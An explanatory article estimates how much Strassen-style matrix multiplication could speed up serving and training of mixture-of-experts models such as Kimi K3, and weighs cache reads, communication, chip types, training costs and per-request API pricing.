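Splitting a model into experts raises the number of users needed. Each expert in Kimi K3 gets one token in 56, so giving each expert 281 tokens would take nearly 16,000 tokens in one decode step. The model's 4-bit weights are faster to read, which lowers this to about 8,400 tokens if the arithmetic runs at the 8-bit rate. That is still a very large number of users for one copy of the model to serve at once.

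Even with enough users, the GPUs have to read much of the data separately for each one. The model stores data about earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. In Kimi K3's 24 full-attention layers, the cache takes at least 25,000 bytes per token in 16-bit form. For 280 users with 100,000 tokens each, the GPUs have to read nearly 700 billion bytes of cache per step, about half as much as all the routed experts' weights. A better algorithm for weight products doesn't reduce the amount of cache they have to read.

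Strassen's method can even slow down decode, because the prepared factors are 1.75 times as large as the original weights. In the example above, reading them takes 59 microseconds instead of 34. To avoid this, a company would have to keep a second, ordinary copy of the weights for decode, or run prefill and decode on different GPUs. Many services already do the latter for other reasons, so this is less of an obstacle for them.

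Communication can outweigh both phases. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE* (2026) simulated Kimi K3 on 192 combinations of server design, network and method of dividing the model. On average, computation took 0.14 of 1.29 seconds, so eliminating it would have made the average run only 12% faster. The average includes some very poor combinations. Times ranged from 0.23 to 3.55 seconds, so the choice of setup mattered far more than any Strassen-style kernel could.

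### What a few percent is worth

DeepSeek's 2024 technical report puts the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million, for 2.788 million GPU hours at $2 each. This figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Since matrix products take less than half of that model's training time, making them 10% faster would cut the cost by at most 4.5%, or about $250,000.

The same percentage saving is worth more on a larger run. *MegaScale-MoE* mentions a production run that used more than 10,000 GPUs for months. If it lasted 90 days, it took about 22 million GPU hours, and a 4.5% saving would be worth about $2 million at the same price. On a $1 billion run, it would be worth $45 million. Wayne's claim in *The Million Dollar Matrix Multiply* that faster matrix products could save millions of dollars in training costs is therefore reasonable for the largest runs.

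But a Strassen-style kernel on a B200 would probably save much less than 4.5%. In the table for Kimi K3, the method clearly helps only with the large attention matrix, which accounts for 23% of the weights a token uses. If all matrix products run at the same speed, a 7% saving on that matrix reduces the total time for products by 1.6%. If products take 60% of the computation time, the whole computation takes about 1% less time. This estimate is for prefill, where the weights stay fixed. The saving would be smaller in training, where the program has to prepare the weights again.

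A saving of 1% is also easy to lose. If the additional rounding error means a model needs 1% more training tokens to reach the same quality, the saving disappears. Developers often make the opposite trade, giving up speed for better training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that was planned to train for about 70 days on 512 B200s. Its developers added an operation that made training more stable and better suited to low-precision arithmetic, even though it reduced training speed by about 5%, equivalent to three and a half days.

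Engineers can often gain more from changes that don't reduce the number of multiplications. ByteDance's system trained a model with 352 billion weights 1.88 times as fast as an older version of NVIDIA's software, mainly by reducing communication and overlapping it with arithmetic. Kurzynski and colleagues found that a newer version of the software that divides a model among GPUs raised the average clock speed by 20% to 25% at nearly the same power. They suspect that its more regular use of memory saved energy, letting the chips run faster.

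### When a Strassen-style gain would reach users

The choice of chip makes the largest difference. On NVIDIA's H20, which has an F/B ratio of only 37, the formula predicts that Strassen's method would take 8% to 12% less time for every matrix in the Kimi K3 table, if each product has enough rows. If products take up 60% of prefill time, that would shorten prefill by about 6%. Decode could benefit too, because a 16-bit product on an H20 becomes compute-bound at about 37 tokens, or 65 with the larger prepared weights. A company that serves a dense model to many users on H20s therefore has a good reason to test the method.

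On a B200 or Rubin, the conditions for a speedup are much narrower. The model needs wide weight matrices that stay whole on each GPU, and the work has to arrive in large batches, as in prefill. The GPUs also need spare memory for the prepared factors. Kimi K3's expert weights are hard to use because they have only 4 bits each. A service with many customers would also have to keep one user's text from affecting another's answer.

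The new kernel must also stay faster than standard kernels as those improve. The AI-written standard kernels in *CUDA-L2* had their largest advantage over NVIDIA's automatically tuned ones, 15.9%, in a test that imitated the irregular timing of a server. If such kernels become available for newer chips, a company could gain more by installing them than by switching to Strassen's method, with no change in accuracy.

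Any remaining speedup affects only part of what users pay and how long they wait. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 per million tokens of input that it has already processed and stored, and $15 per million tokens of output. If a coding agent sends 20,000 tokens, of which 18,000 are already stored, and gets 1,000 tokens back, the request costs 2.64 cents. Only 0.6 cents of that is for new input, the part that needs prefill. If Strassen's method made prefill 1% cheaper and Moonshot passed on the entire saving, the price would fall by 0.006 cents, or about 0.2%.
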